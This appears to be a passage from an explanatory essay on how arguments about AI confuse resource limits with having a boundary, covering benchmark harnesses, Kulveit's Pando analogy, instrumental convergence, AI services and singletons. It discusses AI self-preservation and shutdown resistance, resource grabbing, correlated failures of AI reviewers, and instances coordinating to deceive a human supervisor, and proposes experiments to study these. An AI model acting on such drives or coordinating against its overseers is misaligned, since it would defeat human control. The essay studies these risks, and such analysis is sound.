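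The two descriptions support different conclusions. If the unit is the weights alone, 62.7% was never a limit, because the same weights reached 99.9%. If the unit includes the harness, 62.7% is still an accurate limit for Astra with the Standard harness, and anyone who deploys that system should expect the weaker performance on similar games.

Preserved reasoning can reasonably be seen as a resource for the same unit, because the model has already done the work and the harness only has to keep it. The harness also can't produce these scores by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar features, though that was on the public games, so the two models' scores aren't strictly comparable.

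It makes more sense to treat a model and its tools as one larger unit when the tools are programs that do new work. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so one could say that the harness only gave it somewhere to run them. Compaction is also a mixed case, because it involves selecting what to keep as well as storing it.

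If a harness discards private reasoning after each action, a plan that isn't in the notes disappears, along with the internal states that carried it. By Beckmann and Butlin's criterion, the Standard harness may have tested a series of briefly connected units, while the Provider Adapter may have tested a more continuous unit, although compaction would interrupt that continuity too. This extends their argument, which doesn't discuss benchmark harnesses.

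The comparison with people raises the same question. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. If we count that memory as part of the person, it seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning. ARC Prize answers that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Using that harness also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms. It now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

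Without those labels, readers can easily credit a model with a gain that came partly from its harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. In that harness, the models differ by about 55 points, rather than the 92 points in the reported comparison.

Software vendors have since reported similar jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is the vendor's figure for its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. If the harness's developers adjusted it after studying those games, some of the knowledge needed to win could be in the harness instead of the model.

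## Which arguments about AI confuse limits with boundaries?

An argument about what AI systems will do can go wrong if a premise uses "bounded" to mean having limited resources and the conclusion uses it to mean having a boundary of its own. The conclusion may still be true, but it then depends on an unstated premise. Crediting a model with a gain that came from its harness is a similar error, because it mistakes one unit for another.

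In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit recommends asking whether a conclusion about AI would still hold if we changed our assumptions about what the individual is, or assumed that there was no self at all.

### Would a limited AI think of itself as one physical thing?

Every AI system that anyone can build has limits, so one might expect a capable one to think of itself much as a person does, as a single body with an edge. With the sense of "bounded" marked on each line, the argument is:

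1. Every AI agent that anyone can build is bounded. *(resource-bounded)*
2. A bounded agent is a physical unit with an edge. *(spatially individuated)*
3. A capable agent will describe itself accurately. *(neither sense)*
4. So a capable AI agent will see itself as a physical unit with an edge. *(spatially individuated)*

The word "bounded" changes its meaning between lines 1 and 2. AIXItl has limited resources but no location, and a network of volunteers' computers can have an exact limit on its computing resources without being one agent. The argument would be valid if anything with limited resources occupied a region of its own and were right to identify itself with that region. Language models make this doubtful, because a chip can process many conversations at once, and a conversation can move between chips in different cities. An accurate self-description might have to include both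 facts.

Kulveit's complaint is that researchers borrow their idea of an individual from human beings, not that anyone makes this inference. If we read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we don't ask whether his body or his mind reached the top, because in a person the two go together. With plants, it can be less clear what counts as an individual. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah. We could count it as thousands of individuals, because the other trees stay up if someone chops one down, or as one, because the trees are genetically identical and grow from a single root system. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is often closer to a plant's than to a person's.

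One model can play several personas. Kulveit thinks one persona could probably also move between models, because developers could reproduce it fairly well by training a different model on enough data. If so, a persona could survive a change of weights, hardware and memory limits, and it would be wrong to believe that it was a particular machine.

Kulveit writes that the human sense of a "coherent, stable, bounded self" doesn't match reality, especially for AIs. Here "bounded" means having a boundary, and he isn't denying that AI systems have limits.

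An AI might still come to see itself as a bounded unit because people expect it to. As Kulveit points out, a model's behaviour depends heavily on how it models the person it is talking to. A user who assumes the model is an isolated individual that fears being switched off may get replies that fit this assumption. If those replies appear online and enter the next model's training text, that model has more examples of such a self to learn from. The conclusion could then become true because of human expectations, regardless of the model's limits.

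Asking users to drop these expectations may not help much. A model learns nearly all its concepts from human writing, including the concept of introspection, so its account of itself will draw on human ideas whatever the user assumes. A model that describes itself as fluid and without a self may be repeating ideas from Buddhism. We should therefore treat what models say about their boundaries with caution, whether they claim to have a self or deny it.

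Future models with long-term memory may fit the human description better. A system that remembers its decisions and uses them to guide later ones has a continuity that separate conversations lack. But its self then becomes more definite as its memory limit is relaxed, the opposite of what the original argument would lead us to expect.

A better argument from limits to a self starts from the difficulty of surviving in a hostile or unpredictable world. Thinking takes time and energy, but failing to think at the right moment can be dangerous. An agent that must decide where to direct its effort needs to distinguish what it is trying to keep going from everything else. On this view, robust agency requires a self, meaning a distinction between "I" and "not I" that the agent actively maintains. Even a bacterium does something like this when it regulates the concentration of ions inside its membrane.

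This argument does connect limits with a boundary, but the boundary need not be the edge of a body. Suppose a storage service keeps five copies of every file, on disks in five cities. When a disk fails, the service makes a new copy from the other four. It needs a list of its disks, and so a rule for what is inside. But the disks don't form a connected region, and the list changes whenever the service replaces one. The bacterium also shows that a system can maintain a boundary without any view of itself.

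The argument does support the weaker conclusion that an agent under pressure needs to keep track of what it depends on. An agent that planned with AIXI's formula would be bad at this because it couldn't represent damage to its own hardware. To show that an AI sees itself as a physical unit, we would need to observe it acting on that belief, for example by protecting one server at the expense of others that run the same model. The experiments on model identity measured only how models rated descriptions.

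### Does wanting resources require a self to protect?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

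Because both writers discuss resources and self-preservation together, a reader could assume that the two drives have the same basis. They need different premises. The argument about resources is:

1. The agent has limited resources, and more would help it achieve its goal. *(resource-bounded)*
2. It can obtain more for less than they are worth to it. *(resource-bounded)*
3. It carries out the best plan available. *(neither sense)*
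4. So it will acquire more resources. *(resource-bounded)*

"Resources" is broader here than computation, time, memory and information. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter. But the argument doesn't depend on where the agent is or what belongs to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a version of this argument for an agent that has no location in its world. Their universe consists of n regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and a fixed rule determines each region's next state from its present state and the action there. The agent also has a pool of resources, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates to that region. Its utility depends on the final state sᵢ of each region:

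U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent follows whichever possible plan makes U highest.

The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. An indifferent agent may still take resources from the region. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if some course of action in region i uses up no resources, and yields resources that would let the agent get more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from region i. If the agent does care about region i, and the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ, the same conclusion holds when the yield would let the agent get more than u + Δ elsewhere.

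They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and provides one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight. Suppose region A contains 0, 1, 1 with a weight of 1, and region B contains 0, 0, 0 with a weight of 3, so the agent's utility starts at 2. Its best plan is to burn all of region A and use the energy to change every bit in region B to 1, which gives a utility of 9. If it spared the two 1s in region A, it could get no more than 8. The agent therefore destroys region A even though it puts some value on what is there.

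This agent is short of energy but not of computation, since it always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest two ways to make the model more realistic. The first, "Bounding the Agent", replaces the perfect planner with one that has to use approximations. They think this could reveal further incentives, such as a reason to acquire computing power. The second, "Embedding the Agent in the Environment", makes the agent part of the world. These two proposals are close to the distinction between limited resources and location.

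They find self-preservation "somewhat awkward" to analyse without embedding the agent in its environment, because the laws of their model universe give the agent a special status and nothing in the regions can destroy it. They could add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state, but they regard this as an ad hoc way to represent death. The argument about resources works without such a rule.

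Whether a real AI would take resources in this way depends mainly on how much it would have to use up to get them. Bostrom notes that expanding may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent lacks the technology to do it easily, and that competitors may already have claimed whatever is available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also warn that a theorem about a perfect planner may have little bearing on which plans a limited algorithm will find.

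The argument for self-preservation has to specify what survives:

1. If the agent still exists later, it can do more for its goal. *(individuated)*
2. It carries out the best plan available. *(neither sense)*
3. So it will try to keep existing. *(individuated)*
4. So it will protect the machine it is running on. *(spatially individuated)*

Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It resists being switched off because it can't play while it is off. This robot has only one body, so treating the agent and the machine as the same thing causes no problem. For software, the step from line 3 to line 4 also requires the premise that only this machine can continue the agent's work.

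Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom assumes this. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects systems to copy themselves and spread the copies out, because damage is usually local. He adds that losing any one copy then becomes less catastrophic. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of destruction, independently of the others, and one survivor is enough to finish the task. A single copy has a 90% chance of success, which falls to zero if it is switched off. Three copies have a 99.9% chance, which falls only to 99% if one is switched off. But if all three are in the same building and the main danger is fire, they are hardly safer than one. The agent therefore has a reason to care where its copies are, even if it doesn't identify with any particular place.

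Bostrom points out that designers could build an agent that doesn't value its own survival as an end in itself. It would usually still have a reason to survive as a means to its goals. But software can switch bodies or copy itself exactly, so preserving its goals may matter more to it than preserving a particular implementation. He suggests that a population of programs that swap memories and download skills might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. For some purposes, he says, it might be better to divide the soup into *teleological threads*, according to the final values its processes serve.

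LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry on a website about rationality and AI, describes an extreme case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control. This is the death of an agent if we count agents by machine, but perhaps not if we count them by thread.

Omohundro gives a reason for copies to keep protecting themselves: each can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other copy's. Here a limit on what each copy knows about the others does support a boundary. If a copy could inspect the others' goals perfectly and without using any resources, this reason would disappear.

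An experiment could help show what an AI is protecting. Researchers could give an agent a task, tell it that they will shut it down, and vary whether another copy will finish the task and whether the agent's replacement will have a different goal. If the agent resisted only when nobody else would pursue the goal, that would suggest it was protecting the goal. If it resisted even when an exact copy would take over, it might be protecting the running instance. The shutdown tests with warnings about "the only copy of you" come close to this, but they didn't separate losing a copy from losing the goal.

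### Is an AI service without a clear boundary safe?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, objects to treating every advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent. He points out that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes an approach called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which studies how people produce AI systems, what the systems do, and what they make possible. On his account, AI systems broadly provide services by performing tasks.

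The AI researcher Rohin Shah introduces another use of "bounded" in his summary of this approach. According to Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developers would optimise the services for "specific, bounded tasks" such as translation or medical diagnosis. The tasks are limited in scope, which is different from saying that the service has little computing power or that it has an edge. A reader who ran these ideas together might argue:

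1. AI services perform bounded tasks. *(limited in scope)*
2. A network of such services has no definite inside and outside. *(not individuated)*
3. Something with no definite inside and outside isn't an agent. *(not individuated)*
4. Only an agent can pose agent-like risks, such as acquiring resources without limit. *(neither sense)*
5. So a network of AI services poses no agent-like risks. *(neither sense)*

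Drexler's position is different. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as saying that in CAIS, agents are "a class of service-providing products". His model therefore allows for agents and whatever risks they bring, but he denies that AI progress has to depend on them.

Line 3 is doubtful. Orseau and Ring's pattern in the Game of Life could go on protecting its heart after its boundary had blurred. A network with no agreed edge can also influence its own future as an agent does. Suppose a shop buys three services from three companies. Each month, one predicts that sales will be 10% higher than the month before, another orders enough stock to meet the prediction, and the third buys enough advertising to sell the stock. Sales then rise by 10% a month and are almost ten times as high after two years, although none of the services has growth as its goal. People could reasonably disagree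 about whether the shop, its customers or the advertising platform are part of the network, but the stock orders would keep growing regardless.

The shop's three services only weakly resemble the agents that worry Omohundro and Bostrom. If the owner cancels one service, the other two won't plan a way around her. To make the argument valid, we could replace line 3 with the premise that no part of the network, and no combination of parts, plans for a goal that extends beyond its own task. We could test that premise by watching what the services do when someone interrupts them, or by checking whether any of them can obtain money and computing power without approval, but finding no clear boundary would not be enough to support it.

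A limited task isn't always enough either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check its count again and again. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check improves its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If using resources carries no penalty, it never has a reason to stop. If each check carries a penalty equal to losing 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it stops after two. The goal is the same in both cases, so the penalty for using resources stops the agent.

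Bostrom makes a similar point about space. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to build stronger defences or to calculate better ways to arrange the planet.

Other critics doubt that services would remain limited to separate tasks. Before Drexler's report appeared, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would prefer systems that act to systems that only advise, and that systems able to choose their own computations and training data would also become more intelligent. Suppose an AI takes one second to do each of a task's 20 steps, and a person needs a minute to approve each one. The task takes about 20 minutes with approval and 20 seconds without it. A company whose competitors have stopped requiring approval will want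 to stop too.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide easily into separate parts. Someone writing a book, for example, has to keep the whole argument in mind while revising a chapter. If telling a separate service everything it needs to know takes a lot of work, a single system may do the job better.

These arguments use limited resources to make a case for larger units. Branwen's relies partly on the scarcity of human time, and Ngo's on the difficulty of dividing up information. Both give designers a reason to build systems with goals that span many tasks, though the reason is stronger for some tasks than others. Neither implies that a network of services is already an agent.

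Companies now sell many products that they call agents, much as Branwen expected. This is evidence that people want systems that can act, but it doesn't refute Drexler, since his model includes agents as products. It may also be hard to tell whether a product fits Branwen's picture or Drexler's. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, so an engineer might see a dozen services in what a customer considers one agent.

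### If each instance is limited, is the whole system limited?

The reasoning about collections of AI instances can go wrong without any change in the meaning of "bounded". In this argument, only the unit changes:

1. Each instance is bounded. *(resource-bounded, with limits counted for one instance)*
2. The whole system consists of such instances. *(individuated)*
3. So the whole system is bounded in the same way. *(resource-bounded, with limits counted for the system)*

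The conclusion follows only if combining instances doesn't relax the limit. Suppose a job takes one instance ten hours, and two of those hours are spent on steps that each need the result of the step before. Ten instances can share the other eight hours of work and finish in 2.8 hours. A thousand could finish in just over two hours, but no number of instances could finish in under two. The whole system is therefore bound by each instance's limit on the speed of consecutive steps, but not by its limit on work per hour.

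Information is different again. If ten instances each know a different digit of a ten-digit code and that digit's position, they can open the lock together but not alone. If none of them knows the last digit, the group doesn't know it either, unless it can find it by trial and error.

The same inference can make people too confident in AI systems that check one another. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will miss only 1% of them. But two instances of one model may miss nearly all the same actions, even though they have separate contexts and separate limits, and then the second reviewer hardly helps.

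Kulveit extends this concern from shared errors to shared aims. Many safety proposals set AIs against each other as players in a game, and he argues that game theory's predictions depend on how we identify the players. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand, making the hands fence, and giving each a point for every hit. It is hard to have a real fight, and much easier to choreograph one, because the same brain knows too much about what both hands will do.

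Systems that have similar designs and training data might coordinate without exchanging any messages. If each system predicts what others like it will do, and treats the prediction as evidence about what it will do itself, all of them may act on the same prediction. Kulveit describes this as something like "believing in the same prophecy". He thinks people who assume that an AI has a human-like self may overestimate how coherent one AI is and underestimate how well many AIs can coordinate.

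His toothpicks and analogies show how such coordination could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Researchers could test this by having separate instances play a game without communicating, in which they benefit from deceiving a human supervisor only if they all choose the same action. They could compare instances of one model with a mixture of models from different companies. If the instances of one model matched each other more often, that would be evidence against treating them as independent players.

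### If the whole is powerful, is it one agent?

One can also make a mistake in the other direction:

1. AI systems taken together will have enormous resources. *(resource-bounded, with very high limits)*
2. Whatever has enormous resources is a single agent. *(individuated)*
3. So there will be a single AI agent with enormous resources. *(both senses)*

Line 2 is false as a general rule. Kulveit gives the example of European colonisers, who together transformed continents. Many of the explorers, traders and settlers had no common plan, but shared values and similar economic incentives made their combined effect coherent. A powerful collection of AI systems could have a similarly large effect without being one agent.

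In a well-known 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether very rapid AI progress would happen in one local system, which bears on when power and unity would go together. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and that a single project might overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in many places. Organisations would trade and copy these innovations, so the whole economy could speed up without one system getting far ahead. He pointed out that the shifts to farming and industry had greatly accelerated growth without putting one small group in control of the world.

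Neither of them assumed that power must belong to one agent, since they disagreed about whether it would. "Local" in this debate describes how concentrated the gains are. A system spread over data centres on three continents could be local in this sense if it did not share its improvements with other systems.

Evidence of speed is not evidence that growth will be local, though readers might treat it that way. Suppose there are 100 AI projects of equal capability, and one begins to double its capability every month. If the other 99 double theirs only every six months, then after a year the leader has grown by a factor of 4,096 and each of the others by a factor of 4, so the leader has about 91% of the total. But if the others can copy everything the leader does after a one-month delay, each is half as capable as the leader, which then has only about 2% of the total. The leader grows equally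 fast in both cases, so the difference in its share comes from how quickly its improvements spread to the others.

The argument for local growth therefore also needs the premise that the leading system can keep its gains. Evidence of fast improvement doesn't establish this, as AlphaGo Zero shows. In 2017, DeepMind reported that the program had learned Go from only the rules and, within about three days, overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side of the debate, because a fairly simple system had so quickly surpassed centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is little evidence about systems with general abilities. DeepMind had also published the method, and Facebook released its own implementation, ELF OpenGo, in 2018. The case is evidence that one system can improve very fast, but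 not that its developer can keep the advantage. A company that hoped to keep its advantage, however, might not publish its method.

Even a project with 91% of all AI capability might not be one agent. It could consist of a million instances that work for different customers and never share what they learn. Treating the project as one agent therefore requires a second premise, that its parts pursue a common goal and use its resources for that goal. We could test this premise by looking for instances that give up their own tasks when this helps the rest, or that pass on information without being asked.

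Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a case in which both premises hold. In his paper, a superintelligent singleton is an agent that faces no significant rivals and can set global policy by itself. He doesn't assume that its power would keep it united. He suggests that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it from within, just as a world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier.

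Size could make unity harder to maintain. Bostrom thinks a singleton might send out self-replicating probes, building a sphere of infrastructure that expands at some fraction of the speed of light. Once the sphere was 100 light years across, one side would wait 200 years for an answer from the other. The two sides would still belong to one of Bostrom's teleological threads if they kept the same final values, but if their values drifted apart, the sphere could contain two agents even though it had more resources than ever.
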